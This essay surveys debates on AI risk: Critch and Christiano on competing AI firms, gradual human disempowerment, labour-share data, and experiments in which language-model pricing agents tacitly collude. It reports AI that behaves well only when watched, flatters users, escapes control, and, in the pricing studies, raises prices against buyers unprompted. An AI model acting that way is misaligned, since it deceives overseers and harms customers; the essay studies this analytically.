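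Critch answered that the board itself ends such conversations. At first the AI chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Like the ten firms with their safety checks, every board would prefer that all the boards kept their meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law discourages competitors from making one.

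Christiano still called such a system misaligned. He considered two kinds of AI central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent. One keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants. The other behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its actions will lead to its owner's death.

The second kind of AI is hard to call intent-aligned. Critch's ending seems to need it, but the earlier steps don't. If a board understands an honest warning and still orders the AI to continue because rivals are doing the same, the board is getting what it asked for. The scenario therefore starts as a bad Nash equilibrium among AIs that do what their owners want and ends with AIs that don't, and Critch doesn't identify where it changes.

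It is also somewhat unclear whom a company's AI would serve. Another participant in the debate pointed out that companies usually try to raise their share price, which can hurt their shareholders. For example, a company might pollute the town where its shareholders live, or ruin a rival they have also invested in. An AI that faithfully pursued a high share price could do both.

### Almost aligned, a million times over

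Critch also objected that Christiano was treating alignment as all or nothing. He thinks of it as a matter of degree, and warns against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1:

1^1,000,000 = 1, but 0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Multiplying like this makes sense if each step inherits all earlier errors, as when each AI system designs its successor and loses a ten-thousandth of its faithfulness each time. If errors don't carry over, a million decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of being right, will include about 100 mistakes, which a company could survive. Even if errors do carry over, alignment never falls below 0.9999^100, or about 99%, if the owner fully restores it after every hundred steps. So the most dangerous moment in Critch's story may be when the boards give up their meetings, since the meetings stop errors from building up.

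A few large steps could do as much damage as many small ones. In the debate over gradual disempowerment (humans losing influence as economies, states and cultures stop needing their participation), one researcher imagined a faithful AI telling its owner that it could build a successor, but with only a 90% chance that the successor would be aligned. An owner afraid of falling behind might accept. After seven such successors in a row, the chance that all were aligned would be 48%.

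Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but thought the systems in Critch's story were far below 0.9999. In his view, they could recognize actions that would be much better for their owners but weren't motivated to take them. The two agreed that commercial incentives alone might not make AI safe enough. Critch expected companies to release systems once they were reliable enough to give an advantage over competitors, and Christiano thought many customers would be reasonably satisfied with a misaligned system that appeared to do a good job.

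Even if AI systems are honest and try to serve their owners, competition between them could still be catastrophic, depending on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep human values, whether people would see the harm in time, and whether they could agree to stop it.

### What it costs to keep human values

Critch worries that organisations that aim only to acquire more resources will outcompete those that also care about other things, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if the average savings rate is 99% and yours is 95%, your share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

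In a simple model the loss is smaller. Suppose that wealth grows in proportion to saving and that everyone's savings earn the same return, r. After time t, the wealth of someone with savings rate s has multiplied by e^(srt), while an economy with average savings rate a has multiplied by G = e^(art). The fraction of their original share that this person keeps is therefore

G^(s/a − 1).

With G = 10,000, s = 0.95 and a = 0.99, this is about 0.69. Christiano's saver loses less than a third of their share, not half. Someone who saves much less loses nearly all of it:

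| Savings rate | Fraction of original share kept | Growth in own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000-fold |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

The last row uses Christiano's figure for the world's savings rate in 2021. Even someone who saves at that rate becomes ten times richer, but they can afford only a thousandth as much land as before if land prices rise as fast as the whole economy grows. The growth in a person's wealth matters for things that factories can make more of, while their share of total wealth matters for things in fixed supply, perhaps including political influence.

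Shulman had earlier made a similar argument about a much longer race, between two civilisations spreading through space. One wants to fill space with happy lives and the other wants only to expand. The first can expand almost as fast if it puts off creating happy lives until it has arrived, because it then only has to carry a few extra instructions. Shulman reckoned that these might slow it by a trillionth, so that it would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light years while its rival travelled 10 billion. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

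People need to eat during the takeoff. Critch accepted that supporting them costs very little in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could give a much larger advantage early in a takeoff. The savings model leaves out this advantage because it assumes that everyone earns the same return. Suppose a company is slower because it keeps its board meetings, and earns a return 10% below the average. An owner who saves 95% would then keep 28% of their share instead of 69%, so they would lose more from the slowness than from spending the other 5% on people.

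The model also assumes that owners keep what they own. Christiano thought war and insecure property rights were more likely to cause harm than differences in saving, and pointed out that taxes usually move far more from high savers to low savers than the low savers would lose by saving less. The model starts with someone who already has wealth, whereas a person who lives entirely on wages has no share to keep.

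The model also leaves out externalities. It counts only what people own, so someone could keep 69% of their share and still run out of clean air. Christiano found it implausible that keeping the planet habitable would become expensive compared with the size of the economy. He may well be right about the total cost, but people can still fail to pay for a cheap public good, like the £500 street lamp.

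### Would anyone see the harm in time?

Shulman thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion of the world's output of more than $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. AI was even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest enough not to lie about an approaching extinction, they would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. A handful of states could then force a slowdown, because they would be few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to absorb large losses while staying ahead of smaller rivals.

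Shulman allowed that the situation could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take gigantic risks even with good advice, but probably wouldn't.

Critch answered that the danger might never be obvious enough to bring the leaders together. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that cares only about efficient business, and its AI systems serve it faithfully. The group makes A slightly more productive, but not by enough for anyone to call a meeting. Eventually A's lead threatens B. By then A's leaders have little power over the group, so B lets a similar group grow to keep up.

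Small advantages can accumulate. A country that grows 1% a year faster than its rival doubles its relative size in about 70 years, and one that grows 1% a month faster does so in under six. But AI advisers could do this calculation too, so Critch's story works only if they fail to mention it or leaders ignore them. Christiano also asked why the efficient group would win, since B could invest nearly everything and still give its people rapidly rising living standards. Critch replied that the easiest way for B to invest would be to buy into or copy the group's companies, which explains how an existing lead might grow but not how the group gained it.

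In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on the control and safety of AI this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3%. Both estimates were well below what he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such outcomes and governments had started pressing to regulate the industry.

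Honest advisers can also be wrong. In another of Critch's scenarios, two countries each promise to annihilate the other if their monitoring systems detect an attack, and one system malfunctions. It makes little difference whether the retaliation is automatic or carried out by officers under orders. Another participant adapted this so that each country's AI sincerely recommends making the promise, and the leaders agree because the AI has been right about so much else. Shulman doubted that leaders would give such power to a system so bad at forecasting catastrophe. I still find this the more convincing example, because everyone dies even though each AI tries to help its owner at every step.

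In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, asks whether people could respond as they emerge to problems that arise even when every AI does what its owner wants. By contrast, an AI takeover or a coup might be unstoppable by the time anyone noticed it, and powerful AIs or people would be pushing hard for it to succeed. Davidson also challenges the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so aligned AI might give them more effective control over events.

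Others doubted that good advice would be enough. An honest, obedient AI might tell people that only a massive reform of their government could save them, then decline to help them destabilise that government because that would be illegal.

### Could they agree to stop?

Critch accepted that bargaining has failed when everyone takes part in a system that everyone thinks is bad, and he wished he had used the word "bargaining" more often in his stories. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining. They disagreed about what to do. Critch wanted more researchers to study how companies and states with AI could reach agreements, since technology companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what they wanted. Christiano thought alignment research was the easier way to make progress.

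Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested that people could also delegate the bargaining problem to AI. An aligned AI could design a more cooperative version of itself, and would have a reason to if it saw even a small chance that its rivals would do the same. Similarly, in the scenario *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries.

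Greater intelligence alone wouldn't have saved the ten firms, because they needed a way to make a promise binding. AI might provide one by making every firm easy to inspect, but it might equally make cheating easier to hide. One of the researchers who proposed the idea of gradual disempowerment has said that the whole question may come down to whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. For example, an arms race between neighbouring states might not end even if each state had a brilliant AI diplomat.

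Critch also worried that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate with each other better than the societies could, because simple aims are easier to agree on. Christiano asked for an example, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose out to competitors that charged for theirs. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But a deal like that benefits both companies' owners, and it gives no reason to expect producers everywhere to combine against everyone else.

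One reviewer thought, and Critch agreed, that the Production Web needed both poor alignment and poor coordination, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either.

### Owners who do not mind

Critch has since put forward a version that doesn't depend on AI drifting away from what its owners want. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he argues that some owners will be content for machines to replace humanity. This attitude, which he calls successionism, might come from selfishness, short-sightedness, hatred of humanity or a belief that AI systems are our children. Such owners could have perfectly obedient AI and still build up industries that maintain machines, such as mining, construction and freight, while letting farming and healthcare decline.

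This answers Christiano's objection directly, because every AI does what its owner wants and the victims are other people. It doesn't show that there are enough such owners. Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the change and to grow more powerful as it proceeds. He believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel all right about causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. He bases that estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who may not be typical of developers and are even less likely to be typical of people in general.

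His odds had risen sharply by then. He gave a 35% chance of extinction through losing control of one of the first AGI systems, a further 50% through this gradual "industrial dehumanization", and 15% for survival. He explained in reply to readers of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that the first two figures don't overlap. Extinction caused by an AI that had escaped control and taken over industry would count towards the 35%.

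One of those readers replied that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. The harder part would be agreeing that the danger was real and on what to do about it, and AI could help with both. The savings model supports this. Suppose successionists start with 5% of all wealth and save 99% while everyone else saves 95%. After 10,000-fold growth they hold about 7%. Even if their returns are also 10% higher than everyone else's, they reach only about 17%. To take over, they would need a much bigger economic advantage, force, or a majority that failed to act.

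Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people, especially healthcare, so that powerful businesses have a reason to lobby for keeping people alive. Another reader asked how people could keep that protection without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction.

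## Would markets still serve people if they no longer needed human work?

Critch concluded that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have much of this power only because they are useful. Companies pay people because they need workers, and governments look after them partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, people could lose their influence without any AI trying to seize it.

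The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
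5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all fail together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

The second step matters most and is the hardest to check. Nobody has seen a modern economy that didn't need workers, so nobody knows how much of people's good treatment depends on their being needed.

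### From wages to spending to production

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas produce it mainly to earn money, and customers can afford it mainly because they earn money too. They put pay for labour at about 60% of US output and consumer spending at about 70%. Firms therefore get much of what they pay in wages back as sales, provided they make things that workers want.

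Suppose a chain of cafés replaces its managers, and eventually its baristas, with AI and robots. It saves their wages and keeps nearly all its customers, since few of those customers worked there. But if most firms do the same, their former staff have less to spend, and cafés in ordinary neighbourhoods lose business. The money that used to pay wages goes to whoever owns the machines, and firms start making what those owners want, perhaps yachts or more data centres, even though no firm chose to abandon ordinary customers.

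Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. A calculator still needed someone who knew what to calculate. AI might know that too, and might also do any new jobs that appear.

Firms also have reasons to switch to AI besides the quality of its work. They can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a person takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. People may then stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves firms with fewer skilled applicants and another reason to buy AI.

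Wages may be a poor early warning sign. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. Someone looking only at early wages would conclude that automation was good for workers.

The outcome could be "relative disempowerment", in which people stay well off, or even get richer, while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. In the more extreme version, "absolute disempowerment", entertainment might still be very cheap, but people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because the supply chains that feed them are no longer profitable to maintain.

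### What a household without capital could spend

A simple example shows how much depends on ownership and tax. Suppose a country's average household income is $100,000, labour's share of all income is 60%, and every household earns the same wage. Half of the households own all the capital, in equal amounts, and the other half own none. With no taxes at first, a household without capital has $60,000 to spend. If labour's share falls to 10% and total income stays the same, that household has $10,000.

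| Labour's share of income | Spending of a household without capital | Growth in total income that would restore $60,000 | Tax on capital income that would restore the household's former share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60,000 | None | 0% |
| 50% | $50,000 | 1.2-fold | 20% |
| 30% | $30,000 | 2-fold | 43% |
| 10% | $10,000 | 6-fold | 56% |
| 0% | $0 | Impossible | 60% |

Sixfold growth would bring the household's income back to $60,000, but the average income would be $600,000, so the household would fall far behind in bidding for land. A low labour share therefore leads to relative disempowerment, while absolute disempowerment also depends on growth and the price of necessities.

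Restoring the household's former share means bringing it back to 60% of the average income. If labour's share is w, and the government pays the same amount to every household, the tax rate on capital income has to be

(0.6 − w) ÷ (1 − w).

The numerator is the share of total income that workers have lost, and the denominator is the share that now goes to capital. When w is 0.1, the rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. The owners would be no worse off than at the start, because capital would still bring them 40% of total income after tax and the payment would replace their lost wages. Paying only households without capital would require a rate of 28% and leave each household with the same final income as paying everyone.

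Actual tax rates would probably be higher. If the government also takes 20% of all income to pay for services, restoring the household's share after tax requires a rate of 64% on capital. If it doesn't fund those services but a quarter of capital income escapes the tax, the rate on the rest would be 74%. The calculation also assumes that the tax doesn't discourage investment.

Without the tax, the mix of goods people buy changes more than the total they spend. Suppose households without capital spend everything they earn and owners spend four sevenths of their income, with consumer spending starting at 70% of the total. When labour's share falls to 10%, consumer spending falls only to 59%. But the share of that spending that comes from households without capital falls from 43% to 8%, so firms have much less reason to make what those households want.

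### Governments and cultures that need people less

A government could impose such a tax, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would have less and less reason to. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated surveillance and weapons would make that refusal matter less.

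Some writers compare a future without human work to today's rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison is useful but inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Many democracies also pay decent pensions to retired people, who no longer work. But retired people vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day, and a country where hardly anyone works would have few such workers.

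Culture has depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear as they fail or lose out to other groups. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas themselves, a harmful idea can survive without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

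Kulveit and colleagues point out that using one system to correct another, as when a government regulates a market, can move the weakness elsewhere. With labour's share at 10%, the household in the example would get $50,000 of its restored $60,000 from the government. It would depend on the government for food and rent, while the government would no longer depend on the household's taxes. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also lobby against the payments, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes.

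### Machines have owners

Tom Davidson replies that people can lose their wages without losing all their income. If AI systems earn nothing, the money that used to go to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if the law let AI systems earn wages, firms could make more copies until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. Competition also doesn't require AI to own anything. An investor can let an AI manage a portfolio unsupervised and still keep the profits.

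Davidson argues that if people still have most of the money, they will also decide which culture succeeds. AI may write nearly all the songs, but it will write them for paying listeners. People who fall for manipulative content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are doing well. This seems right for harms that show quickly, but a habit that takes thirty years to ruin someone could spread widely before the harm is visible.

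Davidson accepts that all this points to an extreme concentration of power, and sees that as the larger danger. For similar reasons to Shulman, Davidson doubts that, with aligned AI, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose control. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

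It may matter little to a household without capital whether it has lost its influence to AI or to the owners of AI, but the remedy depends on which has happened. Spreading ownership would help if power had become concentrated among the owners, but would do little if they had lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example fits a shift of power from one group of people to another better than a loss of power by everyone.

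Davidson also tried to build the most convincing scenario in which everyone loses out. In it, about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs compete to sell AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and they adopt beliefs that excuse letting AI use resources for its own purposes. Those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected, but doubted that the slight misalignment would last long, because people would have millions of AI systems working on the problem.

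### Do institutions serve people now?

Kulveit has compared the usual replies to a shell game. If people will lose economic power, the first reply is that the state will redistribute income. If the state may also stop needing people, the next is that democratic culture will keep it accountable, and if culture may drift too, the reply returns to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but each relies on a system that is under the same pressure. The criticism also applies to Davidson's reply, since shares in a data centre are worth something only while courts and police enforce ownership.

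Other people expect aligned AI to solve the problem. Kulveit asks whom that AI would be aligned with, since its builder will probably be a powerful company or government whose incentives weaker AI has already been changing for years. Kulveit also suspects that researchers at AI companies have career reasons to avoid the subject. That might explain why the argument gets little attention, but it isn't evidence that it is correct.

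A later critic accepted the mechanism but disputed the first step, that institutions serve people fairly well today. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. The share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy also rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. If people already struggle to understand and correct their institutions, they are less likely to notice and stop AI weakening their influence.

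Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are partly aligned with what people want, so they can accept much of this. But Gilens and Page's finding raises a problem for the second step. American firms and governments needed ordinary workers throughout those two decades, and this didn't get ordinary people the policies they wanted. Being needed may guarantee them a decent living without giving them much influence over policy.

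### What has happened to workers so far

Labour's share of income in US businesses outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Across the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of income in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they total less than half. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of 60% is based on a different measure from either of these, so comparing it with them doesn't show that labour's share has fallen.

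In the official business series, though, labour's share has fallen a lot, and the fall began long before AI agents. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that the share has been remarkably stable for over a century.

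*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the latest fall in the labor share with earlier ones and finds little sign of a new pattern. As in the two previous downturns, payroll fell relative to output within industries, and shifts towards industries that employ fewer people explained almost none of the change. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly attributes the productivity gains behind the fall mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost control and investment, but he thinks workers' share could fall below 50%.

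On average, US workers' hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.1%. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This pattern is consistent with the early stages of relative disempowerment, but also with an ordinary boom in which profits grow faster than pay.

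*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest US payroll company to compare jobs by how much AI could affect them. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, it found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The falls were concentrated in jobs where AI automates the work instead of helping people do it.

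The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* includes data up to June. A simpler measure of the gap had widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026). Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and there was still no sign of economy-wide job losses. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and some of it opened before generative AI was common. It is also larger in these payroll records than in some national surveys.

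*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) did not find the effect in a national survey. Recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the result. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is counted neither in the exposed occupation nor among the unemployed.

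There is much less evidence about how many decisions firms hand over to AI. In the New York Fed's regional surveys, the share of service firms using AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, and the share of manufacturers rose from 16% to 26%. *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (Athreya, 2026) reports that firms made very few layoffs due to AI and mostly planned to retrain their staff, though they expected to cut back more on hiring. These surveys don't distinguish a firm that drafts letters with AI from one that lets AI choose its suppliers.

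This handover might slow because people have limited time to check AI's work, or firms might stop checking. In *Import AI 447*, Clark describes a paper that warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which agents meet measurable targets while missing what people wanted. For example, a company's AI could close every customer complaint within an hour by frustrating customers until they give up. The company's statistics would look excellent, and output figures for the whole economy could mislead in the same way.

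### What would support or weaken the argument

Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a fall in labour's share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. The reasoning depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch from workers to machines when machines get cheaper. Suppose the price of machines halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, firms use twice as many machines per worker, and labour's share doesn't change. If it is 2, they use four times as many, so capital's income doubles relative to labour's, and a labour share of 60% falls to 43%.

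Labour's share of income was falling for years before AI agents existed, so a further fall wouldn't prove that agents were the cause. The evidence would be stronger if the share fell fastest in the industries that use agents most, and if experienced workers began to lose jobs as well as new workers. Before 2000, labour's share usually recovered late in an economic expansion. A similar recovery while AI use kept growing would count against the economic part of the argument, as would new kinds of work that people kept doing better than AI.

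Even a collapse in wages would not test the political part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If they are right, governments that raise less of their revenue from workers should gradually do less for them, which researchers could look for by comparing countries. A strong counterexample would be a country whose voters got taxes on capital raised as wages fell, and kept them high for decades after most people had stopped working.

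Deciding between Kulveit's fear and Davidson's would require evidence about the owners. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. High figures alone wouldn't show which fear was right, since an owner can delegate nearly everything and stay in charge. Cases where owners overruled their AI systems would be better evidence. If the owners got their way with little harm to their companies, power would have concentrated in their hands. If every company that tried it soon lost its customers to those that didn't, the owners would have lost control too.

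## Do competing AI systems harm buyers without being told to?

Many firms already let software set their prices. Prices are easy to observe, so researchers know more about pricing than about most other outcomes of automated systems interacting. Their main worry is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Because there is no agreement, competition law generally doesn't treat these high prices as illegal.

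### Why a high price can last

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns £100 a day if both charge a high price, and £60 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns £160, while the other earns £20. On any single day, each station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

But the stations meet every day. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price forever. A station that undercuts gains £60 today and loses £40 on every later day. Let δ, its patience, be the value today of £1 earned tomorrow. Keeping the high price is worth 100 ÷ (1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 160 + 60δ ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

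δ ≥ (160 − 100) ÷ (160 − 60) = 0.6.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove the general version. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C each seller's profit at the high price and N each seller's profit at the competitive price. The high price can last only if both sellers' patience is at least

(D − C) ÷ (D − N).

Sellers also need to notice when a rival undercuts them. If they notice with probability ρ, the threshold becomes (D − C) ÷ [D − C + ρ(C − N)]. For the petrol stations, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75 if half of all price cuts go unnoticed.

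Software makes the condition easier to meet, because when a seller can respond within minutes, an undercutter earns extra profit only for those minutes. However, charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium, so even when the condition is met and high prices can last, evidence is needed to tell whether sellers reach them.

### Petrol and rents

The clearest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Stations that chose the software might have differed from the rest in other ways, so they used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

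The Assad working paper of 2020 found that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only for stations that had competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted it and rose by 28% when both did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand forecasting should also have helped stations without rivals and those that adopted it alone. A 28% rise would take a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10, adding about 2 cents a litre to the price at the pump.

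The evidence on US rental housing is harder to interpret. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) cites Calder-Wang and Kim's (2024) study of the apartment market as part of growing evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in practice. The US Department of Justice also sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, over its use of competing landlords' private data. If landlords' data reach their rivals through a shared supplier, the collusion is no longer purely tacit.

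Baek and colleagues show that prices could rise even without shared data or threats of punishment. Suppose a landlord who raises the rent by $100 loses ten tenants if no rival does the same, but only four if a rival also raises the rent. When both raise it, software that tracks only the landlord's own rents and vacancies might record four departures and underestimate how sensitive tenants are to price. It then raises the rent again, and so does the rival's software. In the model, firms that start by trying similar prices can end up charging the monopoly price, which is what a single owner of all the firms would charge.

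The researchers also simulated apartments in Greater Boston, using Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of what tenants want. Rents again rose above the competitive level. But the simulation assumes that the rents observed in Boston were competitive, so it can't show whether tenants there were already paying too much.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, give a reason to doubt that such mistakes would last. In their model, a seller that tracks its rivals' prices earns more than one that ignores them, so every seller has a reason to track them, and prices converge to the competitive level. But these sellers consider only their immediate revenue. Patient sellers could also use tracking to catch anyone who undercuts them, so tracking might correct one cause of high prices while making another more likely.

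### From trial and error to language models

Most laboratory work uses a simulated market from Calvano and colleagues (2020). Two sellers offer similar products, each of which costs 1 to supply. Seller *i*'s share of potential buyers is

e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) ÷ [1 + Σ e^(4(2 − pⱼ))],

where p is a seller's price, the sum covers every seller, and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. At the competitive price, about 6% of potential buyers go without the product, compared with 27% at the monopoly price.

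In the original study, each seller used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each price will earn given the most recent prices. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Critics pointed out that Q-learning needs long and expensive training and that rivals can exploit it. Some also suspected that prices stayed high because the sellers hadn't experimented enough.

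Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set both sellers' prices for 300 periods. Each agent could see past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI, and the two agents could not communicate.

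The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. One set included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets. They averaged 1.69 with the second and were higher with the first, which brought profits close to a monopoly's. A shop owner could write either set in good faith, and asking the model beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem, since ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude.

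To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reran an early period of finished markets, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's price rose by 0.04 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Notes about price wars therefore helped keep prices up, although retaliation was mild. Even with the first set of instructions, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower on average. An agent that knew this could probably have earned more by undercutting.

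When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first set of instructions, prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of markets with the first set of instructions, but in only 29% with the second.

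Language-model sellers can also divide a market between them. In a two-product experiment, the firms did not communicate, yet each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026) later used the same experiment to test enforced rules, which reduced collusion.

### Do differences between sellers protect buyers?

In most of these experiments the two sellers are identical, but real firms have different aims, information and software. Keppo and colleagues tested whether such differences break up tacit collusion, using 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 agents in the same simulated market. They told patient agents to use a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 and short-sighted agents to use 0. The threshold for sustaining the monopoly price in this market works out at about 0.4, so only the patient agents meet it.

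They ran each kind of market ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. The last column below compares the average price with the competitive price for that number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one able to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
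| One patient, one trained Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 15% |

The markets with a Q-learner and those with five sellers never settled, so their figures are for the lowest price at the end.

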